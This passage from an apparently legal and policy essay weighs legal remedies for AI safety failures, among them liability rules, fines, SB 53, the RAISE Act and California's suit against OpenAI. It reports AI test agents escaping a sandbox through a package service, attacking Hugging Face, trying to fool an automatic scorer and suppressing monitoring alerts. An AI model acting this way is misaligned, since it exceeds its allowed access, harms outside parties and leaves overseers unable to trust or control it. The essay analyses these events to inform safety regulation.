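The four questions can survive the challenge because they don't look for a root cause. They concern one barrier on one date. An engineer can find out whether a read-only package service would have closed the agents' route without deciding what the attack was "really" about. Nor does it help much to know that accidents are inevitable in the long run. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a reply to Perrow that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", because the accident may take longer to arrive than the system will last. If a system has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least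 one in ten years is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Cutting the yearly chance of an accident to 1% reduces the chance over ten years to about 10%. Both the safer and the riskier system will have an accident eventually, but people living nearby would prefer the safer one.

The questions can also help with the worry about blame, since they separate people who made a mistake from people who knew of a danger and declined a remedy. An organisation can promise to protect the first group without promising anything to the second. Dekker would answer that somebody with power draws that line with hindsight. That warning is fair, and it is a reason to insist on dated records and to keep the people who establish the facts apart from those who hand out penalties. But a company that runs a blameless review of itself may also spare the executive who turned down the safeguard.

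An investigator who examines barriers one at a time can miss a component that several of them share, such as OpenAI's package service. The investigator should therefore also imagine each shared component failing and count how many barriers would fail with it.

The four questions are harder to apply to slow change. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which daily practice gradually moves away from written procedure and a good safety record makes everyone less careful. UK AISI's outdated judgement about internet access is a similar case. An investigator would learn more from comparing the models for which staff first approved open access with those they were testing in July than from those questions.

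## What each cause implies for law and policy

Lawmakers have remedies for all four causes, but a remedy that works against one can be useless against another.

### Remedies for each cause

When a developer is unwilling to use a safeguard, the law has to overrule that decision or make it expensive. The direct way is to require the safeguard. Perez recounts that in 1893 Congress made interstate railways fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. Such brakes already existed, so Congress only had to make the railways buy them. Negligence liability is less direct, because the legislature names no safeguard and a court decides after an accident whether the developer should have used one. Fines can work even if the omission hasn't hurt anyone yet, which makes them useful against rare disasters.

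These measures do little when no safeguard exists yet. Companies tend to spend too little on finding one because rivals can copy a published safety technique for free, which is an argument for public research funding. Until the research succeeds, a regulator can keep the system off the market, or the law can allow its release under strict liability, which makes the developer pay for any harm the system does, even if the developer was not at fault.

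Limits on release require someone with the authority to impose them. The US government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. Perez notes that an executive order signed a week earlier stated that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models. The government had only a voluntary agreement to rely on when OpenAI, under protest, delayed GPT-5.6 at its request that summer. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Even that power might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plan to release the main model involved. Limits therefore have to cover dangerous internal tests as well as releases.

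To prevent circumvention, a developer needs safeguards that don't depend on the system's good behaviour. Isolation limits what the system can reach, and monitoring helps people notice sooner if it gets out. People must then be able to stop it. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain that ability at every point where people could halt an agentic system, because a stop at one point may leave it running elsewhere. He also wants governments to have emergency authority over the infrastructure such systems run on. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems.

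A stop button works only if someone presses it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alarm of 27 June, so AI companies need to test their staff as much as the switch. They can do this by holding drills, in which someone sets off a realistic alarm without warning and an observer times how long the staff take to halt every copy of the agent.

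A developer who has left a safeguard off by mistake will usually fix it without persuasion, but needs a way to find out that it is off. For example, a program could try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before every test, and cancel the test if the connection succeeds.

People also have to feel safe reporting the errors they find. American pilots who break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA, provided the breach was inadvertent and involved no accident or crime. Because the requirement that the breach be inadvertent is fixed in advance, people who make honest mistakes are protected, but not those who knowingly break the rules. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no comparable, widely used system for collecting reports of near misses.

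### The arithmetic of a fine

Suppose that the law requires a safeguard costing $2 million a year, and that inspectors catch a developer who omits it 20% of the time. A developer that cares only about money will install the safeguard if the expected fine is larger than the cost. If the fine is F, that means

0.2 × F > $2 million, so F > $10 million.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and inspectors catch one in five omissions. If the fine were also $2 million, a developer would expect to pay only $400,000 and would leave the safeguard out. The regulator could raise the fine above $10 million or inspect more often. If inspectors caught half of all omissions, any fine above $4 million would be enough. I would usually prefer more inspections, since judges may hesitate to impose a fine several times the cost of the safeguard, and inspections also catch mistakes.

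Now suppose that no safeguard exists and that the product is expected to cause $5 million of harm a year. A fine for omitting a safeguard would prevent none of that harm, because the developer has no safeguard to add. The fine would only be a charge for releasing the product.

Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it releases the product only if it expects to earn more than that. It would keep a product that would earn $3 million off the market but release one that would earn $50 million, and that product would do as much harm as before, although the victims would receive compensation.

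The economist Steven Shavell worked out the general principle in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He separated how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Let R be a product's profit before any safety costs or damages, B the cost of reasonable care, and H the expected harm that remains even with that care. Under negligence law, a careful developer pays no damages, so it releases the product whenever

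R > B.

Under strict liability it also pays for the remaining harm, so it releases the product only when

R > B + H.

Negligence and strict liability both give the developer a reason to be careful, but only strict liability gives it a reason not to release a product that would do more harm than it earns even if released carefully. If no safeguard exists, the developer can't be faulted for omitting one, so negligence law would allow a product that earns $1 million and does $5 million of harm.

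Strict liability also gives unwilling developers a reason to install a safeguard, even if no court would learn that one was available. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would cut the expected harm from $5 million to $1 million. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $3 million in total with the safeguard and $5 million without it.

There are two good objections to strict liability. First, victims who can count on full compensation have less reason to protect themselves, although courts can reduce the damages of a careless victim. Second, a developer may have to pay for all the harm its product does while earning only part of the benefit. If a model earns $4 million, saves its users another $10 million and does $5 million of harm, strict liability keeps a worthwhile product off the market. A government could subsidise such products, but it would have to know which ones deserved it.

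### Harm too large to pay for

Neither kind of liability works properly when the harm is larger than everything the developer owns. A 0.005% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is also an expected harm of $5 million a year. But a developer with $2 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so it expects to pay

0.00005 × $2 billion = $100,000.

A $2 million safeguard that removed most of this risk would be worth more than its price to everyone else, but the developer would lose money by buying it. Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for the harm they might do take too little care and do too much of the risky activity.

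The law can require such developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to insist on safeguards. But an insurer has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and may refuse to cover $100 billion at any price. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents that reveal a risk of an uninsurable catastrophe. A developer would then pay for some of the danger while it still could. The proposal depends on a jury's estimate of how close an incident came to something much worse, and I doubt that juries would agree on that. The largest risks are therefore hard to manage without rules that apply before the harm occurs.

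### Where current law draws the lines

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316 added this rule to the state's code as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

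This is a sensible place to draw the line. A developer cannot defend itself just by showing that its agent got round a sandbox on its own. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape, which is one way of claiming that it could not have prevented the escape. OpenAI could also point to the flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's software.

California's SB 53 covers only developers of the most powerful models. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days:

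- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning in outline that a model's part in a weapons attack, a serious crime or an escape from control kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

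Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and nobody has reported damage near a billion dollars, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. That classification is debatable because the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which may or may not be part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", and because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The European Union's AI Act also mostly defines serious incidents by harm that has already happened, as Sidhu and colleagues observe.

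The report must include only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It has no question about safeguards that somebody turned down. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

An investigator would learn more from other parts of SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other risks, the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. But the developer writes the framework and can fill it with promises that are easy to keep, as Downs and colleagues said of states. Each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine for one violation is at most $200,000, a tenth of the price of the safeguard in the example above.

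SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A company that wrongly but reasonably believed its sandbox was sealed could say it was sealed without breaking this rule.

The whistleblower rules may be the most useful part for establishing causes. Large developers must give staff who manage these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't have to receive it. Sharing the reports would create dated evidence that a warning had reached people with authority, which is missing from most of the six cases. But the protection mainly covers catastrophic dangers, so an engineer worried about one suicidal user would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

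New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's four categories. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

One clause of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a large developer's right to assert that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. "Factor" is vague enough to include the AI system's own behaviour, an argument that California banned in AB 316. However, the clause doesn't create this defence where none existed. Wiley's lawyers note that the new state office can write rules requiring more information after an incident,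 so New York could add a question about which safeguards the company had considered and rejected.

The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI required companies to analyse the root causes of serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not explained how to do this or what information to use. The final code, published in July 2025, is voluntary but keeps the requirement for companies that sign it. They must report what contributed to the model's harmful output, including any safeguards that failed or were got round. A company could answer fully without discussing a safeguard it had never installed.

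Aviation has a better model, HFACS, which Ezell and colleagues describe. It classifies the causes of an accident at four levels: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the influence of the organisation. An AI company that had to report at all four levels would find it harder to leave out its managers' decisions.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. However, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is objective, so the manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance of what other experts knew. Member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

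The defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered, so a producer can't rely on it merely because it was unable to fix a defect. In 1995, under the previous directive, Germany's highest civil court considered a reusable mineral water bottle that had exploded. The producer could not have detected every hairline crack, but the danger of such cracks was well known, so the court rejected the defence. A developer that knows people can jailbreak its model would have the same difficulty. It could still argue that the model is not defective, because the public isn't entitled to expect perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

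The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and OpenAI had not put its research model on the market.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big legal test of foreseeability may come from California. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

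The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and "deliberately" left out protections that it gives its public products. That is an allegation of unwillingness. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, which leaves open whether that failure was a choice.

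OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also listed steps it had taken since July, including publishing a technical report, notifying the affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

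This reply helps OpenAI because, if every lab has trouble training models to respect limits, OpenAI was probably unable to solve that problem alone. But it also hurts OpenAI, because a danger that every lab has identified is easier to foresee. And the difficulty of training doesn't explain why OpenAI ran the tests without monitors that it already used elsewhere.

The result may depend on how precisely OpenAI had to foresee the attack. Negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. The events of May and June made it foreseeable that agents under test would break into somebody else's computers, but hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board and attack Hugging Face. The broader description of the harm seems right to me, because the same precautions would have protected any victim.

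Some of California's evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the episodes that happened before the attack, and that OpenAI knew about by then, can show what the company should have foreseen. Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure, in October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later OpenAI finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both after the attack. They are good reasons for a court to order changes now, but weak evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen in July. The second also partly supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is hard.

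The complaint also states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published chronology, however, an internal alarm led its staff to the agents, and Hugging Face then confirmed the connection.

Like the states suing over Grok and ChatGPT, California could win part of its case without establishing why the safeguards failed, because its unfair competition claim includes allegations that OpenAI misled the public. Its other claim, public nuisance, may depend on what OpenAI knew. In 2017, a California appeal court held lead paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

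The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, a defendant would owe

80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices. An order to change might be easier to justify than a penalty, because it requires a safeguard that works today, not one that was available in July.

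OpenAI says it has cooperated, but according to the complaint, it answered the subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court can order the company to hand over the internal records, which could show whether anyone proposed monitoring the tests and who decided against it.

### When rivals leave the safeguard out

A company may admit that a safeguard exists and still say it cannot afford to be the only one using it. This is partly a claim of inability, and it can be sincere. Suppose the $2 million safeguard also slows a chatbot, and $8 million of profit would move to faster rivals. A company that adopts it alone loses $10 million. If every company adopts it, customers have no faster rival to switch to, and each company loses only the $2 million.

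If the safeguard prevents $4 million of expected harm, it looks too expensive to the lone company but cheap to the industry as a whole. A court applying Hand's formula should use the lower cost, because the $8 million goes to competitors rather than being lost. Under *T.J. Hooper*, the company also can't excuse leaving out the safeguard by pointing out that its competitors left it out too. So competitive pressure explains why a company leaves out a safeguard, but it does not make the safeguard unworkable.

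Common rules solve this problem better than appeals to conscience, because they remove the advantage of leaving the safeguard out. Some people in the industry say they want such rules. Perez reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed coordinated checkpoints and outside evaluators working inside the companies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Endorsing a limit is easy when it doesn't yet bind anyone, but a binding rule would test whether competition had really been the obstacle.

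Companies could instead agree on safeguards among themselves, but competition law makes that risky, with good reason, because they could also agree to keep safeguards weak. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In a worse case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

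The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing details of a new jailbreak limits nobody's output and can make every product safer. An agreement on release dates or the pace of development is much closer to cartel behavior, even if the companies' fears are justified. A rule made by a legislature or regulator largely avoids this problem, because American companies may lobby for it together and obeying it is not a conspiracy.

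Public rules have their own competitive problems. Large companies may support requirements that small rivals can't afford. SB 53 guards against this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but a well-funded start-up with few sales could build a dangerous model and escape those duties. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a rival elsewhere can avoid it by staying out of the state. A national rule would be harder to avoid, but the Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so a weak national rule could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

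### Rules that need no diagnosis

If a remedy depends on the cause, somebody has to establish the cause before using it. Several rules avoid this.

| Rule | What somebody has to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence liability | A reasonable developer would have used an available safeguard | The evidence is inside the company, and hindsight distorts judgement |
| Fine for knowingly omitting a safeguard | Somebody with authority knew of the risk and turned the safeguard down | Managers have a reason not to know |
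| Strict liability | The system caused the harm | It fails when the developer cannot pay |
| Required isolation or monitoring | The safeguard was missing | The requirement can go out of date |
| Duty to report incidents | A listed event happened | A narrow list misses important events |

Strict liability is the most attractive of these for ordinary harms. The developer usually knows better than any court whether a safeguard was workable, and if it has to pay either way, it has a reason to act on that knowledge. A court still has to decide whether the system caused the harm, which would be hard in a case like Adam Raine's.

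Required safeguards suit catastrophic risks better, because an inspector can check them before anything goes wrong and they don't depend on the developer's wealth. They work best when they specify a result rather than a method. A rule that agents under test must not be able to reach outside systems would have covered both the open connection in Anthropic's tests and the package service at OpenAI, while a rule requiring one brand of sandbox might have covered neither. Strict requirements do stop some useful research, including tests that need internet access, so a regulator needs a way to grant temporary exceptions with set end dates.

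A regulator can also act before it knows the cause. After a serious incident, it could require the developer to pause the activity, preserve its logs and messages, and show that the immediate route to harm is closed. These requirements would not imply that anyone was at fault.

Deciding whom to punish and what to repair still requires a diagnosis. Strict liability may give a company a reason to prevent the next attack, but the company has to find out whether better training, a sealed network or a quicker response to alarms would stop it.

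The law can make diagnosis easier by deciding who loses when evidence is missing. Under the Product Liability Directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer that claims nobody could have discovered the defect also has to prove that claim. Under a similar rule for safeguards, any developer that claimed it could not have prevented a failure would have to produce its test results, its risk assessments and the proposals it rejected.
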